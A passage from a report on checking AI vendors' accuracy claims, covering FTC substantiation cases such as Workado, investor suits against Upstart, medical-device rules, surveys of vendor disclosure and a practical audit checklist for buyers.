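Cleland and colleagues also want testers to repeat these comparisons as new products and versions appear. Using the same photographs each time would reintroduce the problem of test-set reuse, even though no vendor has seen the images. This matters little on a test as large as London's. If 20 versions each had a true sensitivity of 90%, the best score among them would exceed 90% by less than half a percentage point by chance on London's 24,479 referable cases, but by about three points on Tanzania's 379. A screening programme can avoid the problem by testing each round on new visits, since London's programme produces about 100,000 a year.

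Old results may not apply to the product now on sale, because it may have changed since the test. The London researchers sent their invitations in 2022 and published in December 2025, and most of these products get regular updates, according to the UK review. Several vendors had also adapted software that normally runs in the cloud. The researchers checked that the adapted copy gave the same results as the vendor's own, but they did not check that customers were using that version.

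Even a current result can belong to a different product with the same name. The best result in the US test was for a use of EyeArt offered only in versions sold outside the US. In its commentary on the test, Eyenuk praises EyeArt's performance, then explains in a regulatory note that the researchers had tested it for detecting any retinopathy, on photographs from a Topcon camera. The version cleared by the FDA was for detecting more-than-mild retinopathy in photographs from two Canon cameras.

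## Regulators' cases and the evidence they can demand

A vendor can refuse to join a blind comparison more easily than it can refuse a regulator who asks what evidence it had for an advertisement. In the United States that regulator is usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC must show that a claim or omission was material and likely to mislead reasonable customers. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out in comments to the agency that it doesn't have to show that any particular customer was fooled.

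### What a seller must be able to prove

Under a policy the FTC set out in 1984, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before the advertisement runs. The evidence that provides this basis is called substantiation. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting proof and what experts in the field would expect. If the advertisement refers to a particular kind of proof, such as a laboratory test, the advertiser must have that proof.

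A vendor must have evidence for an accuracy claim before advertising it. A vendor that advertises 95% accuracy in January and runs its first test in March has broken this rule, even if the test shows 95% accuracy.

A regulator's task is much easier than a researcher's. Kapoor and Narayanan needed complete data and code to find the data leakage in the civil war forecasts. The FTC can ask a vendor for the test behind its accuracy figure. If there is no test, or it covers something other than what the vendor claimed, the agency can act without working out how the figure went wrong. If the vendor has a test that looks sound, the FTC has to show why it is inadequate and faces the same difficulties as any other auditor.

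### Workado's 98% claim

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, sold a tool that checked whether a person or an AI program had written a text. Unlimited use cost $49 a month from September 2023 to August 2024. On its website, the company advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and other programs, and said it had trained the detector on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. It also presented false alarms as a strength, claiming the tool was good enough to flag human writing that sounded robotic.

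The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that Workado had neither built nor tuned the model behind the tool. It was a free model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and used no blog posts, Wikipedia entries or text from the other programs Workado named.

The students tested the model on academic and other text and put the results online. According to the FTC, Workado took its figure from the academic results and ran no test on the marketing copy and other plain writing that its customers mostly submitted. On a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text, the best accuracy the students measured was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written part.

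Sivesind and Winje (2023), in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, give more detail on the academic test. Their figures for accuracy, sensitivity and positive predictive value are consistent only with a test in which about half of the texts were AI-written. If the same was true of the other test, and the FTC's two figures come from a single run, the results were:

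| Text tested | Accuracy | AI text caught | Human text cleared (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 98.2% | 99.7% | About 97% |
| Not academic | 74.5% | 53.2% | About 96% |

On these assumptions, the model recognized human writing almost as well outside its own field, and nearly all the loss in accuracy came from AI text that it missed. Even so, if a teacher used the tool in a class where one essay in ten is AI-written, about two in five of the essays it flagged would be by a person.

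The FTC's publicity described the result less carefully than its complaint did. In a press release announcing the proposed settlement, the FTC gave 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, and an official said the tool had done "no better than a coin toss". The 53% figure is the model's sensitivity, the share of AI-written text it flagged. A coin toss would also have flagged half of the human writing, so its accuracy would have been 50%, well below the model's 74.5%. The comparison is fair only for someone who wants to know whether a detector would catch their AI-written copy, which is how the complaint uses it.

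The press release also attributes the 53% figure to "independent testing". The students who did the testing had no ties to Workado, but they were connected to the model. The FTC's case relied on their published results, which customers could have read before subscribing.

Nothing in the complaint suggests leakage. The FTC says the students tested on data held out from training, so the 98% figure may well be accurate for research abstracts written by ChatGPT. The FTC faults Workado for advertising that figure for other kinds of text. The same students had also published detectors trained on mixed text, including one with an F1 score of 0.997 on Wikipedia text. Workado could have started from a more suitable model, though it would still have needed to test it on marketing copy.

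### What Workado must now do

Workado settled with the FTC and, in the *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025, neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The account above is therefore the FTC's case, not a court's finding. An FTC complaint means only that the commissioners had "reason to believe" a company had broken the law.

Under the order, Workado may make a claim about how well its products detect AI-generated content only if the claim is not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for it. The order defines this as tests or other evidence that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. Workado must have the evidence when it first makes the claim and each time it repeats it, so a test of an older version may no longer be enough.

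The order also lists the records that Workado must keep for any test it relies on. They resemble what an auditor would ask for, and each could expose a different fault:

| Record Workado must keep | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Steps taken to prevent overlap between training and test data | Duplicates and related cases |
| How the processing of test data differs from that of training data | Leaks from data preparation |
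| Sources of the test data and the share of cases in each class | An unrealistic base rate |
| Reasons why the test data suit the expected use | The mismatch alleged in this case |
| Preliminary and intermediate analyses | Reporting only the best of several results |
| Tests and complaints that contradict the claim | Selective reporting |

The list is less complete for products that forecast events. It doesn't mention when each input became available, which is what an auditor most needs to know about a sepsis alert or a trading strategy. It also doesn't expressly require a count of the versions tested, though the preliminary analyses might show that number.

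Customers don't get to see these records. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a requirement that Workado post a statement of the supporting evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The order has no such requirement, although one of its definitions still refers to a provision with that title. Workado only has to tell its subscribers by email that it has settled, that the FTC says it lacked proof, and that it has stopped making the claim.

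The order requires no fine and no refunds. It runs for 20 years, and each violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

### IntelliVision and Evolv

The FTC brought two similar cases in late 2024. Both companies settled, so these accounts also rest on allegations. IntelliVision, a California company, advertised that its face recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had no racial or gender bias, and was trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people and used a program to create variants of those pictures. Such variants add less information than pictures of new people would.

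The FTC could also point to outside evidence, because IntelliVision had submitted its software to NIST's face recognition tests. According to the FTC, the company's programs were not among the 100 most accurate tested, and their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The order bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or performance across groups, and requires competent and reliable testing before the company makes further claims about either.

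Evolv, based in Massachusetts, sells AI-assisted scanners that schools and stadiums use to screen visitors for weapons. The FTC alleged that Evolv claimed its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. The evidence came from the scanners' use in schools. In October 2022 a student carried a seven-inch knife through an Evolv scanner and stabbed another student with it. The FTC said school officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Any detector involves some trade-off between missed detections and false alarms, so a claim to avoid both needs unusually strong proof.

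Evolv's settlement bars unsupported claims about detection and false alarms, and it gave some schools the right to cancel their contracts. For a school with years left on its contract, the right to cancel is a more useful remedy than an email.

### Investors' suits over Upstart

Investors can also sue over accuracy claims, but they have to prove more than regulators do. They generally have to show that a company made a materially false or misleading statement, that it knew this or was reckless about it, and that the statement caused them a loss.

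Upstart runs an online lending platform that uses AI to estimate how risky each loan is. In August 2025, its technology chief, Paul Gu, told investors that Model 22, a new version launched that May, had increased Upstart's "separation accuracy advantage" over a textbook credit model by 17 percentage points, to 171.2%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so this figure has to be a comparison with the textbook model. Gu also described the model's performance another way, saying that 87.5% of the inaccuracy remained to be solved. An investor who heard only the first figure would probably have formed a much higher opinion of the model.

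In the third quarter Upstart's revenue was $277 million, below its forecast of about $280 million, and the company cut its full-year revenue forecast from $1.055 billion to $1.035 billion. Executives said the model had reacted to economic signals by approving fewer people and charging higher rates. The proportion of loan enquiries that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. The chief executive, Dave Girouard, said the system was working as designed but was "maybe overreacting". Upstart's shares closed 9.71% lower the next day.

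Anthony Dunn, a shareholder, sued on 7 April 2026. His *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) alleges that Upstart overstated Model 22's accuracy and hid its tendency to overreact to bad economic news. Dunn points out that the company raised its revenue forecast on 5 August, more than a third of the way through the quarter, and that Gu later described the model's caution early in that quarter as a choice they had "knowingly" made. He also cites Girouard's sale of more than $13.5 million of shares between May and November.

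It is less clear whether any of this makes the accuracy figure false. Gu's claim was about separation, meaning how well the model distinguishes borrowers who will repay from those who won't. The alleged fault is in calibration, the overall level of risk the model assigned. Gu told analysts that part of the problem was sampling error in matching the model to the wider economy, and that the company had since cut this error by about half. A credit model can rank borrowers very well and still treat all of them as riskier than they are, so the 171.2% figure could be correct even if investors were misled about revenue.

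The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) says one would expect a lender to get into trouble for approving too many bad loans, not for being too careful. It counts this as the eighth AI-related securities suit of 2026.

The case went to Judge James Donato in the federal court for northern California, and investors had until 8 June 2026 to apply to lead it, according to *Upstart Holdings, Inc. (NASDAQ* (2026), a notice from the law firm Kessler Topaz. An older suit suggests that a ruling could take years. In 2022 other investors alleged that Upstart's AI could not properly account for interest rates and other economic conditions. In September 2023 a judge rejected part of Upstart's request to dismiss that suit, and in March 2025 allowed it to proceed as a class action, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, a database of such cases.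 It was still open in June 2025, three years after it began.

### Evidence required before sale

All these cases began after customers or investors had relied on a claim, but regulators can ask for evidence earlier for a few kinds of product.

In the US, the FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device. Makers of the highest-risk devices must supply evidence that their products are safe and effective. Most AI devices take an easier route, where the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial. For a new kind of device of low or moderate risk, the FDA can ask for more. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease, after considering a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The system detected more than mild disease in about 87% of the patients who had it and correctly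 ruled it out in about 90% of the rest. Those figures are lower than many vendors advertise, but they come from a planned trial in the kind of clinic where the product would be used.

In January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices keep test data independent of development data and report results for different patient groups. Such guidance isn't binding, but a maker that ignores it can expect questions from the agency.

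Many prediction products never go through FDA review. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. Hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model for years without FDA authorisation. In 2022 the FDA said in guidance that it considers software a device if it raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis. In 2024 it authorised an AI sepsis test from another company, Prenosis. It revised the guidance in January 2026. A hospital should ask a vendor whether the FDA has authorised its product and, if not, which exemption the vendor relies on.

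A separate US rule covers prediction tools built into health records software. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified records systems have had to give users information about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, its training data, its performance on data from the same source as the training data and from elsewhere, and who carried out any external validation. The rule sets no minimum accuracy, and developers can state that some of the information is not available. Even a missing entry is useful, because a hospital that sees no external validation listed knows it may have to test the tool itself. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping these requirements, so buyers should check whether they still apply and write them into the contract if not.

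The European Union's AI Act goes further in its written requirements. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include credit scoring, several kinds of policing and education software, and many medical devices. Providers must test these systems against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, using data that represent the people concerned. They must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare that level in the instructions. Choosing the measure in advance would stop a vendor from picking whichever of its scores looks best. But the Act sets no number for "appropriate", and most providers outside medicine and biometrics may assess their own compliance. Products that forecast share prices or customer loss are generally not high-risk.

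Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. A buyer told that a product "complies with the AI Act" should therefore ask who assessed it and which duties applied at the time.

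### The FTC's 2026 proposal on accuracy

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, issued in July 2026, argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers an AI system's output in ways they would not reasonably expect. It applies this even to companies that do so to comply with a state law, and gives Colorado's AI Act as an example. Truthful statements about what the model aims to do might avoid the problem. The proposal does not address inflated accuracy figures, though its title may suggest that it does.

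An executive order directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when developers alter AI outputs because of state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). Earlier FTC work on AI, including the case against Workado, mostly concerned what companies claimed their products could do. Those claims would still come under the older substantiation rule.

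Groups that seldom agree objected to the FTC's AI policy proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The free-market R Street Institute shares the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state laws, but its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) warns the agency against using Section 5 to police AI systems' output.

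Other critics dispute the FTC's idea of accuracy. The law firm ZwillGen argues in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the proposal misunderstands both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, rejects what it describes as the FTC's premise that correcting a system for bias makes it less accurate.

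The NCLC's objection depends partly on what the labels record. Suppose a lender trains a model to reproduce its staff's past decisions, and the staff wrongly refused some applicants from one district. Correcting the model would make it agree less with those decisions, which would lower its measured accuracy even if it predicted repayment better. If the labels are actual repayments, a correction could make the predictions worse. The effect has to be measured for each product, because a general presumption in either direction will sometimes be wrong.

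The FTC's commissioners approved the proposal for its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) by two votes to none, and comments closed on 31 July. It was still a proposal at the end of August 2026, when the official record showed no effective date. A final policy statement would explain how the FTC interprets the law, but it would not be a new law.

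### Whether existing law is enough

These cases can't show how common inflated figures are. There are only a handful, the FTC chose the ones it brought, and those ended in settlements. An agency with limited staff tends to pick cases it can prove with little work, and in Workado's case the contradictory results were already online.

In regulators' cases, published results from the model's own developers, a government laboratory's tests and a customer's experience were each enough to lead to a settlement. None of the three FTC cases depended on data leakage. The F-Squared case did, but an employee had already found the mistake. A vendor whose 98% accuracy came from having the same patients in its training and test data would have a test to show the regulator, and the figure might go unchallenged unless someone examined the data.

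Ordinary consumers can't investigate accuracy claims themselves, which is a strong reason to require outside tests. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a privacy group, gave this reason when it asked the FTC to make Workado submit its claims to an independent auditor. Enforcement is also slow. Workado's advertisements ran from at least November 2022 to June 2024, and the order came 14 months after they stopped. Voluntary testing leaves gaps too, since most vendors eligible for the London eye-screening test didn't take part.

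The FTC refused EPIC's request and a similar one from the Center for AI and Digital Policy. It agreed that evidence for claims matters and can include independent testing, but said its order already addressed the conduct in the complaint. A more general argument for relying on existing law is that it covers every product without anyone having to define "AI" or design a test for each use. R Street similarly wants states to enforce general laws against fraud and consumer harm instead of each creating its own system for AI. Mandatory tests would also take time and money, since just installing and checking each product took months in London, and vendors change their products often.

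An outside test can also measure the wrong thing. An auditor who tested Workado's detector on research abstracts would probably have confirmed the claimed 98%. A rule that requires testing therefore has to specify whose cases the auditor uses, or it will give official approval to misleading figures.

The argument for mandatory testing is strongest for products such as sepsis alerts and weapons scanners, where errors can injure people who had no part in choosing the product. One good test can also serve many hospitals or schools. For a $49 subscription, requiring the seller to post its evidence beside its claim might have done more than mandatory testing, at a lower cost. The FTC described this duty but left it out of its order. If Workado had been under it, customers could have seen that the 98% figure came from research abstracts.

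## What vendors disclose and what buyers check

A customer who doubted Workado's 98% claim could have found the students' test results online. For most AI products, buyers can find much less information. Several researchers have counted how much evidence vendors publish, and others have surveyed hospitals across the US about how often they run their own tests.

### Veterinary AI

AI tools for vets in North America need no federal approval before sale, so vendors choose what to disclose about them. Brundage (2026), in *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure*, tried to find every clinical AI product on sale to vets there during one week of November 2025. The search covered exhibitor lists from three veterinary conferences, business directories, app stores and the web. It produced 1,353 records, and 71 products qualified. Nineteen read medical images, 47 work with text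 (for example, by writing up consultations), and five do specialised jobs such as guiding cancer treatment.

Brundage scored each vendor's public documents on 25 items, including the size of the training data, whether the test set was separate from it, and known failures. A document counted as public if a vet could read it without buying the product, booking a sales demonstration, signing a confidentiality agreement or asking the vendor for it. Claims like "world-class accuracy" scored nothing, as did "95% accurate" unless the vendor added something like a sample size, a confidence interval or a citation to a study.

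Forty-five of the 71 vendors disclosed none of the 25 items. Seven of the 19 imaging products had a peer-reviewed study or documented accuracy figures, and five had a description of a separate test set. Among the 47 text products, only one met each of those standards. Text products are harder to test, since two good summaries of the same consultation can differ, but their vendors could still describe the training data.

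Even a good study may cover only a small part of what a vendor sells. Brundage found that imaging vendors often cite a study of one condition, such as an enlarged heart, while marketing a product they say detects dozens.

The audit also has weaknesses. Brundage did all the scoring alone, and some of the published figures fail the kind of consistency check that works on vendors' figures. The highest reported score, 55.6%, is impossible because each of the 25 items is worth four percentage points. Three comparisons have identical counts, one product in 19 against none in 47, so their p-values should be identical, but the published values are 1.0, 0.50 and 0.29 (0.29 is correct). Neither error affects the main finding that most vendors published nothing.

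### Radiology and other medical AI

Makers of medical AI usually have to satisfy a regulator, but the public may not see the evidence. The European Union requires clinical evidence before a medical device can carry the CE mark, and that evidence stays private. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) therefore searched for published papers on 173 CE-marked radiology products, updating van Leeuwen and colleagues' 2020 review of 100 products. In the US, the FDA publishes a summary of each decision. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries for 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023 and searched for related papers.

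| Survey | Products | Share with peer-reviewed evidence | Share with details of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage, veterinary imaging | 19 | 37% (includes documented accuracy figures) | 26% described a separate test set |
| Brundage, veterinary text tools | 47 | 2% (same definition) | 2% described a separate test set |
| Antonissen and colleagues, European radiology | 173 | 66% | Not counted |
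| Lin and colleagues, US medical devices | 691 | 39% | 47% gave a sample size, 18% the number of sites |

These shares are only roughly comparable because Brundage looked at what vendors showed on their websites, while the other two teams searched the research literature themselves.

The European share nearly doubled in three years, from 36% in 2020. Much of the rise came from older products. Of the 85 products that appear in both reviews, 39% had a paper in 2020 and 81% had one in 2023. The published figures imply that only about half of the newer products had one. A product may lack a paper because it is new, which may also explain why Lin and colleagues found papers for 44% of the devices cleared before 2021 but only 32% of those cleared later.

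Fewer products have independent evidence. Antonissen and colleagues checked the authorship, funding and declared interests of the 421 papers added since 2020 and judged 45% of them independent of the vendor. The share of products with at least one independent paper could be much lower if the independent papers cluster on a few well-known products. If papers on little-studied products are independent as often as the rest, a product with only one paper is more likely than not to have no independent evidence.

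The FDA summaries often leave out accuracy figures. Only 24% gave a sensitivity, 22% a specificity, and about 6% a positive predictive value. Some of these gaps are reasonable, because the FDA's list includes whole scanners, for which sensitivity may mean little. The sample sizes are harder to interpret, because Lin and colleagues call them training samples in one place and just samples in another, so the 47% may not all be test sets. The median was 300 people. In a test of that size with 150 positive cases, a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about five points either way.

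Buyers also need to know who the test patients were. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covers the stand-alone tests of 20 products approved in Japan. For 16 of them, the public record gave the number of cases but no breakdown by age, sex or ethnicity, and none of the 20 had a complete breakdown. Journal papers report somewhat more. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* covers 545 validation studies of radiology products, of which 392 gave patient numbers by age, sex or ethnicity. Only 77 also gave the product's performance for the same groups, so a hospital with mostly elderly patients would usually have to test how well a product works for them.

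Evidence that patients benefit is even scarcer, although the count depends heavily on what qualifies as evidence. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 FDA-authorised devices to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival. Antonissen and colleagues found that 31% of European radiology products had evidence beyond accuracy, but they counted studies of whether radiologists read scans better with the software. The American count also relies on trial numbers linked from the FDA's pages, so it could miss other trials.

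### What a buyer can infer from a paper or its absence

A vendor that publishes nothing may still have an accurate product. It may show its results to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, or may have satisfied a regulator in private. Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly note that the FDA does some of its monitoring out of public view.

A published paper doesn't mean that the figure is sound either. The preterm-birth studies whose results collapsed on reanalysis had all passed peer review, and surveys like these would have counted each one as evidence. None of the surveys checked for leakage. Brundage came closest by asking whether vendors described a separate test set, but a description can't show that the separation prevented leakage.

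### What hospitals test for themselves

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they test it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 national survey answered by about half of the hospitals invited. Of the hospitals using predictive AI in their records system, 82% had tested the accuracy of at least some models on data from their own hospital or health system, and 71% had tested all or most of them. Another 15% didn't know.

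Hospitals with fewer resources tested less. The breakdown below appears to count hospitals that had tested all or most of their models:

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested in 2023 | Tested in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% |
| Customers of the largest records vendor | 69% | 80% |
| Customers of other records vendors | 53% | 52% |

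The gap between system and independent hospitals grew from 22 to 35 points in a year, mostly because system hospitals improved by 10 points. The three-point fall among independent hospitals is well within what chance could produce, since only about 170 of those in the 2024 survey used predictive AI. The same hospital may be large, urban and part of a system, so the table can't show which of these caused the difference.

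Hospitals could also easily answer yes to the survey question. It asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a test at a sister hospital was enough. A sister hospital's result can be a poor guide, because Epic's first sepsis model performed very differently at hospitals within one network. The question also didn't ask how hospitals ran the test or what they found, so a year-long silent trial and a quick look at last month's alerts would both count.

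Few of these test results reach other buyers. Hundreds of hospitals have used Epic's models, but the Northwell review found only 22 independent studies of them. If most hospitals do test the models, most are not sharing their results.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found from the 2025 survey that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI. Hospitals with the highest operating margins were 13 percentage points more likely than others to use it, after adjustment for size, location and other differences. The paper does not report who tests it.

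Even hospitals that have bought the software have little money for checking it. In a market-research survey of 182 hospital leaders, described by Advisory Board (2025), 80% said it was hard to verify vendors' AI claims without a formal system for overseeing AI. Large health systems planned to spend a median of 6.8% of their IT quality or safety budgets on that oversight, while small hospitals planned to spend 2.3%. This survey is weaker evidence than the national survey, but it supports the same conclusion.

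### Why independent tests are scarce

A test result is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy. Suppose a good test of a sepsis model costs $300,000 and would save each of 100 hospitals $10,000 by sparing them a poor purchase. Together the hospitals would save $1 million, but no single hospital would pay for the test, and each would do better to wait for another to publish a result.

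*There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines who could supply public tests of legal AI, such as tools that answer research questions or review contracts. It finds that the organisations with enough money and access have conflicts of interest, while the more trustworthy ones lack money, expertise or access.

Vendors have the product, staff and funds to test their tools, but they profit from a high score and can choose the task and the cases. Paxton AI, which sells a legal tool, announced more than 94% accuracy on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". According to Guha and colleagues, the task was to spot whether one court case had explicitly overruled another, and programs that only count words do it almost perfectly. Thomson Reuters published an error rate of 10% for its legal research tool only after academics found that the tool made things up in 33% of their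 queries. Both figures could be right if the company's questions were easier, but outsiders cannot check without seeing them.

Medical vendors have a further reason to avoid expensive tests. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors value start-ups more for winning FDA clearance than for proving a benefit, and that insurers pay for cleared devices with or without evidence on outcomes. A trial therefore costs money and risks a bad result for little return.

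Buyers know how they use a product, but a law firm that finds out which tool works best has a reason not to tell its rivals. Trading firms probably have the same reason. Hospitals seem to have less reason to keep results private, because many of the people who run tests there are academics whose careers benefit from publishing, as the Michigan studies show.

Academics have no stake in sales, but they often can't access legal tools that vendors sell only to institutions. They also need lawyers to grade answers by hand, which is expensive. Journals reward the first test of its kind much more than a repeat on next year's version of the tool, although a buyer may need the repeat more.

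Public bodies could cover the whole market, including tools used by people who can't afford a lawyer, but most lack the technical staff and budget. Legal questions add to the cost because the right answer to a question about eviction can depend on the county and change when the law does.

### Reasons for keeping test data private

Vendors have some good reasons to withhold test data. Medical records and clients' legal documents are confidential, and lawyers' duties to their clients can even stop a vendor from seeing how customers use its product. Publishing a test set can also ruin it, because developers may then train on its cases, either deliberately or by accident when they scrape the web. A vendor may regard its data sources and labelling methods as trade secrets.

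These reasons for withholding the cases hardly apply to a description of the test. A vendor can state how many patients it tested, at how many hospitals and in which years, what share had the disease, and how it ensured that no patient appeared in both the training and test data. None of that identifies a patient or helps a developer memorise an answer, and little of it would help a competitor. An independent tester can keep the cases themselves private, as NIST does with its photographs.

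### Ways to pay for independent tests

Guha and colleagues don't recommend a single remedy. They propose three arrangements, each for a budget about a tenth the size of the one before:

| Budget | Arrangement | Model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | One independent body chooses the tasks, keeps the test data private and repeats the test regularly | NIST's face recognition tests | Needs lasting funds and expert staff |
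| Medium | Vendors, buyers, academics and public bodies share the work | MLPerf, a joint project that measures the speed of AI hardware | Large firms may steer the choice of tasks |
| Low | Grants pay for a few narrow tests | Academic research projects | Leaves most products untested |

In the shared arrangement, public bodies would help choose the tasks, academics would design the test, law firms would supply money and lawyers, and vendors would give technical help. Firms that paid might want to see the results first, since otherwise their rivals would get the same information for free. Delaying publication by a few months could be acceptable if the test would not otherwise happen, but AI products change quickly, and after a long delay the public would get results for versions no longer on sale.

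The high-budget version has the best record, because NIST's tests have worked well for face recognition. It still depends on vendors submitting their products, and most vendors invited to the London eye test did not submit theirs. Funding won't fix that unless large buyers also require testing before they buy.

With a small budget, Guha and colleagues would first test legal tools for people who can't afford a lawyer, because those users are the least able to judge an answer and have the most to lose from a wrong one. The same reasoning would favour testing the products that small independent hospitals buy, since fewer than half of such hospitals that use predictive AI have tested most of it themselves.

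## How to carry out an audit

A hospital that can't wait for a public test can do part of an audit itself. How much it can check depends on what the vendor lets it see. Most buyers get documents, many can also run the product on their own cases, and a few auditors, usually regulators or researchers, get the training data and code. The checks that need the least access also tend to cost the least, and a claim may fail one of them before the auditor has to ask for more access.

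| Access | Check | Faults it can find | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Questions about the test | A measure, outcome or population that doesn't suit the buyer | Leaks the vendor hasn't noticed |
| Documents | Arithmetic on the published figures | Impossible figures, an unrealistic base rate | Most leaks, because a leaky test can still give consistent figures |
| Product | Fresh local cases from past records | Inflation from copied cases or test-set reuse, a different population | Inputs that staff filled in or changed after the event |
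| Product | Simple baseline | A product that adds little | Leaks |
| Product | Silent trial | The same faults as fresh cases, plus inputs that arrive late or in the wrong format | The cause of any fall |
| Data and code | Dates when inputs became available | Later information in the inputs | Copied cases, test-set reuse |
| Data and code | Search for duplicates and shared people | The same case or person in training and test data | Relatives, and copies altered too much to match |
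| Data and code | Removing an input and retraining | A score that depends on one suspect input | Other inputs that carry the same information |
| Data and code | Shuffled labels | Test labels reaching the model through the pipeline | An input that encodes the outcome |
| Data and code | Splitting by time and site | A score that depends on familiar periods or places | An input that encodes the outcome everywhere |
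| Data and code | Code analysers | Training and test data that mix in the code | Faults already in the data, versions tested elsewhere |

An auditor cannot tell from these checks how many versions a vendor tried. Testing the product on new cases removes the inflation in accuracy caused by reusing a test set, but an auditor can confirm that reuse only from the vendor's logs.

### With documents only

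An auditor who has only documents should put these questions to the vendor in writing:

- At what moment does the product make its prediction, and did every input exist by then?
- What counted as the outcome, and who recorded it?
- Whose cases were in the test, from where and when, and what was the base rate?
- Did the developers split the data by person, date or site, or at random?
- How many versions did they score on the test data?
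- What is the confidence interval, and how did they calculate it?

Once the auditor has the answers, they can compare the claimed figure with the base rate, a simple baseline and independent results on the same task. An honest answer about whose cases were in the test would have undermined Workado's 98% accuracy claim, because that figure came from tests on research abstracts. When a prediction is made matters most for products that update continuously. For example, the AUROC of Epic's first sepsis model fell from 0.87 to 0.47 when researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had acted.

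Three published guidelines cover these questions in more detail. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist of what a paper on a medical prediction model should report. PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging such a model and has 16 questions about how the developers built it and 18 about how they tested it. REFORMS (2024) has 32 questions, including a group on leakage. It applies to machine learning research in any field, so it is a better fit than the two medical guidelines for a product that predicts customer loss. A buyer could ask the vendor to fill in TRIPOD+AI or REFORMS, then use PROBAST+AI to judge the answers.

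The guidelines make gaps in the evidence easy to see, but they can't reveal a mistake the vendor doesn't know about. Kapoor and Narayanan found that nobody could have caught the leaks in the civil war forecasts by reading the papers, and a completed checklist would probably have repeated the errors.

Buyers may also want a language model to read the vendor's documents. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge experiments. They took experiment plans from published machine learning papers, planted one flaw in a copy of each, and asked models to pick the sounder plan. The flaw typically changed about 2% of a plan of roughly 1,000 words. Each model saw every pair once in each order, and the best models chose correctly both times for 78 to 79% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

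That score understates the models' ability because the researchers had removed pairs that several models found easy. But it also overstates how well the models would do in an audit, where there is only one document and no sound version to compare it with. The models also tended to prefer a flawed plan that looked more specific or conventional. One model noticed a leak but still chose the plan that contained it, partly because the plan disclosed the leak. A vendor report could win approval in the same way by being long and detailed.

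Language models can still find ordinary data leakage. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws* (2026), several models reviewed a paper reporting near-perfect hand-gesture recognition, and all concluded that the same people probably appeared in the training and test data. This was a single paper with a well-known type of fault. For now, a language model is more useful for drafting questions to the vendor than for clearing a product.

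### With the product but not its code

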